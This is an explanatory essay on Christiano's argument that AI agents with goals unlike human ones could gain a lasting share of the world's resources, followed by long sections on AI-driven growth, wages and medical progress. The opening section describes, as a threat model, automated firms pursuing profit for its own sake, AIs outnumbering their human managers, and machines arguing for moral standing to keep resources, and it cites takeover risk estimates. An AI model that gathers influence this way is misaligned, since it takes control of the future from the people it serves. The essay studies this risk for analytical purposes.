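# How far AI agents' goals, rather than human goals, would shape the long-run future

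## Why AI agents' goals could shape the future alongside human goals

People shape the future by planning, investing, passing laws and building things to get the outcomes they want. So far nothing else on Earth has done this on a comparable scale, but AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may come to do it too. If their goals differ from what people want, some part of the future could go to ends that no person cares about. How large a part, and how much that would matter, are questions of economics and ethics as much as of computer science.

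A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, and changes its actions when circumstances change. A chess program fits this description within the game, because it switches to another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. The game is the same whether or not the program wants to win the way a person does, so describing machines as having goals doesn't require any view about whether they are conscious.

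### Christiano's three impacts

The modern statement of the subject is *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, an essay Paul Christiano published on his blog, Rational Altruist, in August 2014. Christiano is an AI researcher who later co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that helped make ChatGPT possible. In the essay, he described what he considered the most important consequences of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, at least as well as they do it (many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI). He put the chance of such AI arriving in his lifetime at more than one in five.

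He expected growth to speed up at least tenfold, so that four years could bring more change than the previous two hundred. Human wages would fall, probably very far, because machines would eventually do everything a person can do. Most people would stop working, and if they stayed rich, it would mainly be because they owned some of the machines. He also expected that human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future.

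Christiano did not expect any of this to happen all at once, and he presented little of it as new. The economist Robin Hanson had already written about growth and wages in an economy of human emulations (software copies of human minds), and Christiano credited many of his points to the researcher Carl Shulman. He wanted to separate the impacts so that people could judge each one on its own. He looked forward to rapid progress and an end to compulsory work, but someone can share that hope and still worry about what goals the machines will pursue.

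### How a second directed force could arise

The argument about values starts from the many processes that will shape the world over the next fifty years, such as possible asteroid strikes, shifting tectonic plates, and bottles piling up in landfills. None of these processes has an aim, and together they push the world in a more or less random direction. Human wishes work differently, because people do whatever they expect will bring about what they want. People who want a building to keep standing, for example, might mend the roof or lobby the council.

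Over a long enough time, a weak force that always pushes in the same direction can move the world further than a stronger one that pushes at random. Suppose an undirected process moves the world one step a year, forwards or backwards at random. After 10,000 years, the world will typically be about 100 steps from where it started, because most of the moves cancel out (the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps). A force only a tenth as strong that always pushes the same way will have moved it 1,000 steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of human effort, since people want conflicting things and much of their work cancels out too. It also leaves out undirected events, such as a large enough asteroid impact, that would end the process altogether. Still, it explains why Christiano put goal-directed forces in a separate category. Goal-directed agents also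 adapt by looking for ways around obstacles, which undirected forces such as rivers don't do.

Christiano thought people's growing capability was a great cause for optimism because it gives their deliberate actions more influence relative to everything else. If humanity survives for long and no rival force appears, the world should end up much as people want it to be. He meant human wants broadly, including the wish for a rich and diverse future and concern for other forms of life. He worried about processes with narrower aims, such as a self-replicator that aims only to fill the universe with copies of itself.

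Human organisations give a faint idea of how a rival force might begin. Christiano wrote that it would be surprising, though not unthinkable, to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources and using them for a corporate mission of no interest to any human being. This is prevented today because PepsiCo is a group of people working together, and the law obliges them to act in the interest of other people.

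Automation could take the people out of that arrangement. An autonomously managed PepsiCo might aim only at its own profit but keep selling drinks that customers like, which would give society a reason to let it continue. Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish instrumental goals, such as money or staying in operation, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, from final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. Profit is instrumental for a shareholder, who spends it on a house or a child's schooling. For the automated firm, profit could be final, and accumulating it would then serve no further purpose. Society might instead require the firm to pursue profit only to the extent that this benefits people, but Christiano thought that sounded complicated and would not predict whether it would happen. He chose firms because they are familiar, but the same thing could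 happen wherever people hand over decisions.

The scale of the work machines could do would make it hard for people to keep all the important decisions and use machines only as assistants. Christiano imagined machines doing as much work as 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Even if all of the world's 7 billion people became managers, each would oversee the equivalent of 1,000 workers, and then 10,000, all better at planning than their manager. He expected AIs left to run themselves to outnumber and outperform those under close management. He also expected little resistance, because he thought most people do not care much whether those who hold resources share their long-term values. Machines might also argue persuasively, and with some justification, that they deserve equal moral standing, and an increasingly cosmopolitan society would then hesitate to take their resources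 away.

Christiano flagged all this as speculative. The step from delegation to lost influence is probably the weakest. A manager with 10,000 subordinates who want exactly what she wants loses very little by leaving them alone. The machines' numbers and superior planning would make them a rival force only if their aims differed from those of the people who set them to work, and the difficulty of managing them is not by itself a reason to expect that.

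The essay leaves the outcome open. Machines might make decisions that serve human interests, as a good lawyer does for a client. They might share human values or hold other worthwhile values, in which case the future could go well even after people had stopped supervising anything. Or they might use their influence to push society towards things people find uninteresting or less valuable. The outcome depends largely on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims match what its developers, its users or humanity want. These groups can want different things, so a machine that maximises profit exactly as its designers specified is well aligned with them but may be badly aligned with everyone else.

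### Why the most speculative impact ranks highest

Christiano considered faster growth and falling wages relatively likely. He doubted that governments would regulate strongly enough to prevent either, and he expected their net effect on human welfare to be large and positive. He was less certain about the influence of machine goals. He thought it would probably be negative, but that coordination, through political regulation or among researchers, had a better chance of preventing it, partly because prevention would cost much less. Yet he considered it more important than the other two from a long-run humanitarian perspective.

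The ranking makes sense if the effect lasts, because growth determines the amount of resources, but machine goals could determine how they are used. The relevant quantity is long-run influence, the share of the world's resources that ends up serving a given set of goals. If machines with worthless goals permanently held 30% of that influence, faster growth would increase the wasted resources along with the rest. Christiano (2014) had argued a few months earlier, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences, unlike the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago.

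In the extreme case this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could happen without killing anyone, for example if people lived comfortably but owned only a small share of the economy, and machines used the rest for something pointless. Christiano's ranking of the three impacts rests on a moral view as well as on forecasts, so a reader who gives little weight to the distant future may rank them differently.

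Christiano has since come to see the danger as far more urgent. In November 2026 he gave three public talks, the Hinton Lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He believes the chance of an AI takeover would be around 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and that the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development does not slow down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to the world Christiano might have outlined in 2016.

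These are one well-informed person's judgements, and they concern a takeover, which is more abrupt than the change described in the 2014 argument. The automated PepsiCo requires only that its owners and managers gradually stop making decisions, not that anyone seize power. The worry about machine goals would therefore remain even if the estimated risk of a takeover were low. The new timing does affect one part of the old ranking, because a year or so leaves little time for the coordination that Christiano once hoped would prevent the harm.

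### Where agents stand in late 2026

Agents are not yet human-level AI, but they are getting closer quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, measuring how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's product page *Claude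 Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model, which the company announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

METR's time horizons describe tidy work better than messy work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders score their work holistically instead of by algorithm. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. This suggests that they succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human a few hours, whereas METR's estimate is 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data of this kind that forecasters who extrapolate METR's chart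 greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. The trend seems more reliable than the horizon lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

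The most telling development for Christiano's argument may be AI agents managing other agents. Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. That is about the number of workers per person in his 7-trillion case, but here an AI manages the workers, while a person still decides what the project is for.

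### The questions on which the answer turns

Whether AI agents will steer much of the future depends on their goals, particularly whether training leaves them with final goals that differ from human ones. It depends just as much on what they control, because an agent with strange goals but no money, authority or compute (the computing capacity that AI systems run on) would change very little. How long their influence lasts also matters. Companies go bankrupt and governments lose elections, and influence that people can take back is much less worrying than influence they can't. How bad the result would be is partly a moral question, since some AI goals might be worth pursuing even though no human holds them.

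These considerations multiply, so anyone confident that AI agents would be harmless or powerless, or that their influence would be temporary, has reason to think the danger is small, whatever they believe about the other two. But even a small danger needs to be weighed against the benefits of accepting it. Automation could bring growth, better health and relief from poverty, which would matter a great deal to people alive now.

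## How automation speeds growth and what it does to wages

In some economic models, growth speeds up and wages fall, as Christiano expected. In others, growth speeds up and average wages rise. In still others, growth barely changes for decades. Much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about the last few tasks that people still do.

### Two routes to faster growth

For about two centuries, output per person in industrialised countries has grown at a fairly steady rate, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has also stayed fairly steady. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why adding capital, such as machines and buildings, could not alone have produced this growth. A building firm with one driver gains little from a second excavator, and an economy with far more machines than people to run them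 can produce little more by adding machines. Output per person has kept growing because better technology has made workers more productive.

AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit, because an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and educate people. Trammell and Korinek describe this as letting capital "self-replicate". Suppose machines worth $100 produce goods worth $50 a year without human help, and their owners spend a fifth of that on more machines. The stock of machines and its output then grow by 10% a year, whatever happens to the population. If 5% of the machines wore out each year, growth would be only 5%. Full automation therefore leads to very fast growth only if the machines pay for themselves quickly or their owners reinvest a lot.

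AI could also do research, which would let capital "self-improve". A better chip design or a cheaper battery makes many machines more productive at once, and the number of human researchers would no longer limit how fast people get such improvements. The two processes reinforce each other, because more machines do more research, better technology raises what each machine produces, and the extra output pays for more machines. In models where this feedback is strong enough, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both, and they cite an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu of about a 50% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold if AGI arrives this century.

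Self-replication slows if the machines need something in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals. Research has diminishing returns because scientists tend to make the easier discoveries first. Both processes also slow if people still have to do an essential part of the work. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert.

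### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens if none of the essential work needs people any more. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who studies automation and also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that someone has found a way to do every kind of work with compute, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines, and that the amount of compute then grows without limit. For any one task, the amount of work that gets done is

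X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing the task, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. If α is 1,000, then 1,000 units of compute do the work of one person. A task that machines can't do at all has an infinite α, and AGI makes every α finite. Some values may still be very high. People might accept an AI therapist only if it were far better than a human one, for example, and Restrepo treats the extra compute this would take as part of the cost of replacing the therapist.

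Restrepo assumes that the economy's output comes from all its tasks together and that doubling the amount of every task doubles output (constant returns to scale). He calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows indefinitely. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. A task is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that task stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

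In this economy, compute eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people alone maintained the power grid while machines did everything else. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of maintenance would stay the same while the rest of the economy grew. An extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable until it was worth using some compute for the job. The same change need not happen in hospitality, because the economy can grow without more of it.

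This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising in what each does relatively best. Specialisation can't last here because one partner keeps growing while the other does not, and a partner that is large enough ends up producing both goods.

Once compute can do any task, Restrepo can measure people in the same units as machines. Someone doing a task with an α of 1,000 frees 1,000 units of compute for use elsewhere, so she adds as much to the economy as 1,000 units of compute would. She contributes most by doing whichever task within her skills would take the most compute to replace. Adding up these amounts for everyone gives H, the compute equivalent of all human work. If every task is a bottleneck, total output becomes

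Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the machine compute in the economy and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that stays entirely with people adds a further amount, which can't exceed what those people would be worth at the compute cost of replacing them. Before AGI, people and machines each made the other more productive, but in this limit their contributions simply add together.

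In this formula, H stays fixed while Q grows, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute. A worker earns A multiplied by the compute she saves. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead, and one who offered less would lose her to a competitor. Her wage stays above zero because compute is still scarce. People doing supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise employers would automate their jobs.

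The labour share can be no higher than H/(Q + H), where Q is machine compute and H is the compute that workers save, so it tends to zero as Q grows. If 100 workers each save 10 units of compute, H is 1,000. With 1,000 units of machine compute, the workers receive half of all income. With 9,000 units they receive 10%, and with 99,000 units they receive 1%. Output is fifty times larger in the last case than in the first, but each worker earns the same wage in all three. The labour share falls because nearly all of the additional income goes to whoever owns the compute.

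Restrepo then assumes that compute also does research. Technology improves faster when more compute goes into research, but each advance makes the next one harder. He uses β to measure how much harder. In the long run, technology grows at 1/β times the growth rate of compute, and output grows at 1 + 1/β times that rate. If β were 3 and compute grew by 30% a year, technology would improve by 10% a year and output would grow by 40%.

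This is very fast growth, but the rate doesn't keep rising. That result depends on Restrepo taking the growth of compute as given. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on building compute, better technology would make compute grow faster, and growth would keep accelerating until something else ran short.

The path to this limit depends on what holds automation back. If the methods for automating tasks exist but compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually, people have time to move to other work, and total wages rise in the meantime. If compute is plentiful and the methods arrive one at a time, wages can rise or fall suddenly. Workers whose skills machines can't yet replace may earn a large premium, which disappears once machines can do the last of their tasks.

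Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares this with the American building trades, where workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other projects. This is only weak evidence for the model, because shortages in any construction boom could produce the same premium.

### How far machine compute is from human compute

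Restrepo's figures can be used to estimate how much machine compute would have to grow to match human compute, the point at which the labour share would fall to half. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, so eight billion people would perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. He puts the capacity of all machines at about 10²¹, which would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold, or about 16 to 23 doublings.

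His figure for machines rests on an estimate from early 2023, and the stock of chips has grown greatly since. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a world total of about 4 × 10²² operations per second. Machine compute would then need only 11 to 18 more doublings. The two totals aren't exactly comparable, because the newer one counts low-precision operations and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers only the main makers of AI chips and uses the chips' rated speeds.

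If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, all the chips in the newer total could still replace only 40,000 to 4 million people. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which means it doubles about every nine months. At that rate, machines would match human compute between about 2034 and 2039. In Restrepo's limit, three more doublings would then reduce the labour share to at most about 11%.

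Compute can keep growing at this rate only if AI first makes the economy much larger or chips much cheaper. Eleven doublings would multiply compute by about 2,000. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would account for roughly an eightfold increase over eight years. Annual spending would have to rise about 250-fold to provide the rest. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so a 250-fold increase would bring it above today's total world output.

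The number of operations in a brain is also a poor guide to the cost of replacing a worker, which in the model depends on how much compute an AI system needs to do the job. Better algorithms can lower that amount. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite an estimate that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. Similar progress on the cost of running AI systems could let machines match human work long before they matched the brain's raw speed. But jobs that are easy for people and hard for machines could take far more compute than a brain uses.

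### Why wage forecasts disagree

In Restrepo's model, machines can do everything, yet total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Christiano had expected wages to fall under those conditions. Restrepo argues that a small group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before AGI. A competitive economy would keep them in the AI economy only if they added at least as much to output there. The average wage therefore can't fall below its old level, although some workers may earn less.

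Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is much more pessimistic. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, he guessed that there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that this will happen within 100 years. He reasons that AGI acts like an enormous increase in the number of workers. If the other things needed for production do not grow as fast, each additional worker produces less, and competition pulls everyone's wage down.

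A standard production function, with illustrative weights of 0.6 on labour, 0.3 on capital and 0.1 on land, shows the size of this effect. If AI multiplied the workforce by a thousand and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 94%. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would fall by half, and better technology that doubled productivity would return them to their original level. If the formula left out land and the weights on labour and capital added up to one, increasing both by the same factor would leave wages unchanged.

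The two forecasts therefore differ on whether anything besides compute and human labour is scarce. In Restrepo's model nothing else is, because he counts the machines' energy as part of compute and assumes that compute can keep growing. Each extra unit of compute then always adds at least some minimum amount to output, which keeps wages up. If land or materials also limit output, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and human wages fall along with the value of compute. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about the zone without AI fails in this case, since its residents would have to compete with machines for land. He argues that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but this would do little for people who own no land.

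Christiano's prediction needs the same additional assumption, or a similar one. If a machine can replace a worker, her wage can't exceed what the machine costs, but that cost could be higher than what she earns today.

Barnett's argument is stronger for the distant future than for the next 20 years. He thinks that rapid innovation may keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives, but that innovation must eventually slow. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, the value of labour would depend on scarce resources. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. Machines would remove that floor if they could do the same work with less energy than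 a person needs. This reasoning doesn't establish when that would happen, so the 1 in 3 figure is mostly a judgement about timing.

Thompson and colleagues, who discussed Restrepo's chapter at the conference where he presented it, object that he compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, when today's workers already use computers and benefit from them. Going from partial to full automation could lower these workers' wages, even if they still earned more than they would in an economy without compute. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. All of these forecasts concern wages rather than living standards, which could stay high if people received dividends or government support.

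### The case for slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that growth could speed up slowly even with very capable AI, because production has "weak links". A restaurant with infinitely fast dishwashing still serves only as many meals as its cooks can prepare. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce limited output.

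In their formula, if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than 20% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3. That result is sensitive to the elasticity, since GDP would more than triple at 0.75 and the gain would be unlimited at 1.

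Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential tasks, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, a sign that the model has left out some physical limit.

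Those remaining tasks also determine who receives the income. If machines eventually do everything, the share of income going to capital rises to 100%, much as in Restrepo's model. If people must always do a small part of the work, such as 3% of all tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero and the income goes to workers, because machines make everything else so abundant that only human work is scarce. In the simulation based on historical patterns, economic growth looks almost the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so growth statistics could be of little help in predicting which outcome will follow.

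Restrepo's results are consistent with these simulations. Restrepo assumes that machines can do all the essential work and have enough compute for it, while Jones and Tonetti estimate how long it might take to reach that point. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow.

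Jones and Tonetti's estimates also depend on an unusual source of data. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, and when. From its answers, they calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across American business. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The dates in the simulations depend on this number, but the weak-link argument doesn't.

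Thompson and colleagues point to further obstacles to growth. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on services such as health care and education, so the economy can't grow simply by producing more of everything in the same proportions. Some work, such as professional sport, would lose its value if a machine did it. But they show that this need not stop growth, because AI would only have to do enough tasks to let output expand without limit. Cost may be a more serious problem. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper at many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

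They also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer because they do many calculations in parallel. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, but much of that increase came from higher spending, and it is unclear whether the economy can grow fast enough to keep paying for such increases.

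Some forecasts for the next decade are much lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 1% to productivity over ten years. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years. Both forecasts concern AI adoption over the next decade, not an economy with AGI, so they do not contradict Restrepo's long-run results. But they suggest that the gains may arrive slowly even though AI is improving quickly.

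### What researchers had measured by 2026

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers adopted AI early and each stage of their work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier.

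The tools raised how often developers saved a set of changes by 40% when AI only completed their lines of code, by 140% when they also used agents that worked alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that worked unattended. With all three kinds of tool, the amount of code rose about seventeenfold, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and the number of software releases to users by only 30%.

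Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The similarity gives some support to the weak-link view, though the software figure describes stages of one production process and may not hold elsewhere. The gains also grew with each generation of tools. If agents learn to review code reliably, the bottleneck could ease quickly.

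The number of new apps has risen in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of apps in their first three months has not yet risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit. Books show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

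There is less evidence that AI has affected pay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly but that their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years. Those years came before most of the progress in agents, so the finding is weak evidence of how more capable systems will affect wages.

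AI's clearest effect on national output so far comes from spending on data centres and equipment. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. The estimate measures that spending, so it would be just as large if the equipment turned out to produce very little.

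## What automation could do for health and poverty

How much economic growth improves people's lives depends on what the extra output buys and who gets it. Some of the benefit comes as lower prices. If food prices halved, a family that lives on $3 per person a day and spends $1.80 of it on food would have 90 cents more per person each day for other things. Faster research can produce things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that stops Alzheimer's disease. AI can also provide expert services to people who have none, such as a diagnosis for someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor. Many people would also be glad to give up their current work if they still had an income.

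### The present burden

About 61 million people died in 2023, or about 167,000 a day, according to the World Health Organization's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a rounded figure of 170,000 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Heart disease caused by narrowed arteries killed 9.5 million people, stroke 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million, dementia 2.1 million and diabetes 2 million. Most of these diseases become more common with age, so someone cured of one at 85 may soon die of another. This is why the most ambitious forecasts involve slowing ageing itself.

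In the poorest countries, seven of the ten leading causes of death are communicable diseases or conditions linked to childbirth or poor nutrition. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV are still in the top ten, although doctors can already treat all three. HIV deaths in these countries fell by 62% between 2000 and 2023, which suggests how much can be gained by getting existing medicine to more people.

Progress against poverty has stalled. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, a tenth of humanity, live on less than $3 a day, and that this share has not changed since 2019. About 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) estimates that around 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, and he credits much of the decline since then to periods of rapid economic growth in countries like China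 and South Korea. But he calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the share will rise to about 15% by 2050, adding more than 600 million people. Without AI, the world may not keep getting better for the very poor.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Besides analysing data, it would direct laboratory experiments through robots or human assistants.

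Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as gene sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, that make many other discoveries possible. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some also came long after they first became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could work on them at the same time.

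He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

He expects medicine in the compressed century to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years.

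The lifespan forecast is more speculative. Amodei notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and that a second doubling would continue the trend. But as he acknowledges, much of the first doubling came from preventing deaths in childhood. The second would require slowing ageing, which medicine has not yet been shown to do in people. He points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but results in rats often don't carry over to humans.

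### Clinical trials

A new drug still has to be tested in people, which takes time. Amodei accepts this but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the benefit was clear. If AI designed drugs that worked that well, Amodei thinks the whole process might take about a year.

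Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to speed up clinical trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course.

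Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, and about 84% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a final-stage trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Drug companies have largely stopped investing, even though they can predict quite well which drugs will work.

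Suppose 4% of untreated patients would break a bone within three years. By a rough calculation, a three-year trial would need about 10,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that prevents a quarter of those fractures. If the drug prevented three-quarters of them, about 840 people would be enough, or researchers could keep all 10,600 and see enough fractures within about three months, provided the drug worked immediately. A drug that is more likely to work saves little time, as Teslo says, but one that works much better could save a great deal. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI finding treatments with very large effects, and even these would need longer trials to reveal side effects that take years to appear.

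Better measurements could also shorten trials. Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours, where they accept them only about half the time. AI could help identify new surrogates, but getting regulators to accept them can be slow. For bone density, this took 12 years, mainly because companies held the trial data separately and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work.

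This problem is worst for ageing, because proving that a drug extends life could mean following people for decades. Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan therefore depends on finding a reliable early measure of ageing. AI models also need data from human trials to better predict how drugs will affect people, but today they learn mostly from data on cells and animals. Teslo recommends making small early trials easier to start, as Australia does by letting an ethics committee approve most of them without a separate review by the national regulator.

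### Getting treatments to people

The COVID-19 vaccines also show how much can go wrong after approval. The first became available at the end of 2020, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the disease directly killed 9.4 million people in 2021, up from 5.3 million in 2020. New variants and reluctance to get vaccinated explain some of those deaths, but factories also needed time to make billions of doses, and many poor countries waited months for supplies.

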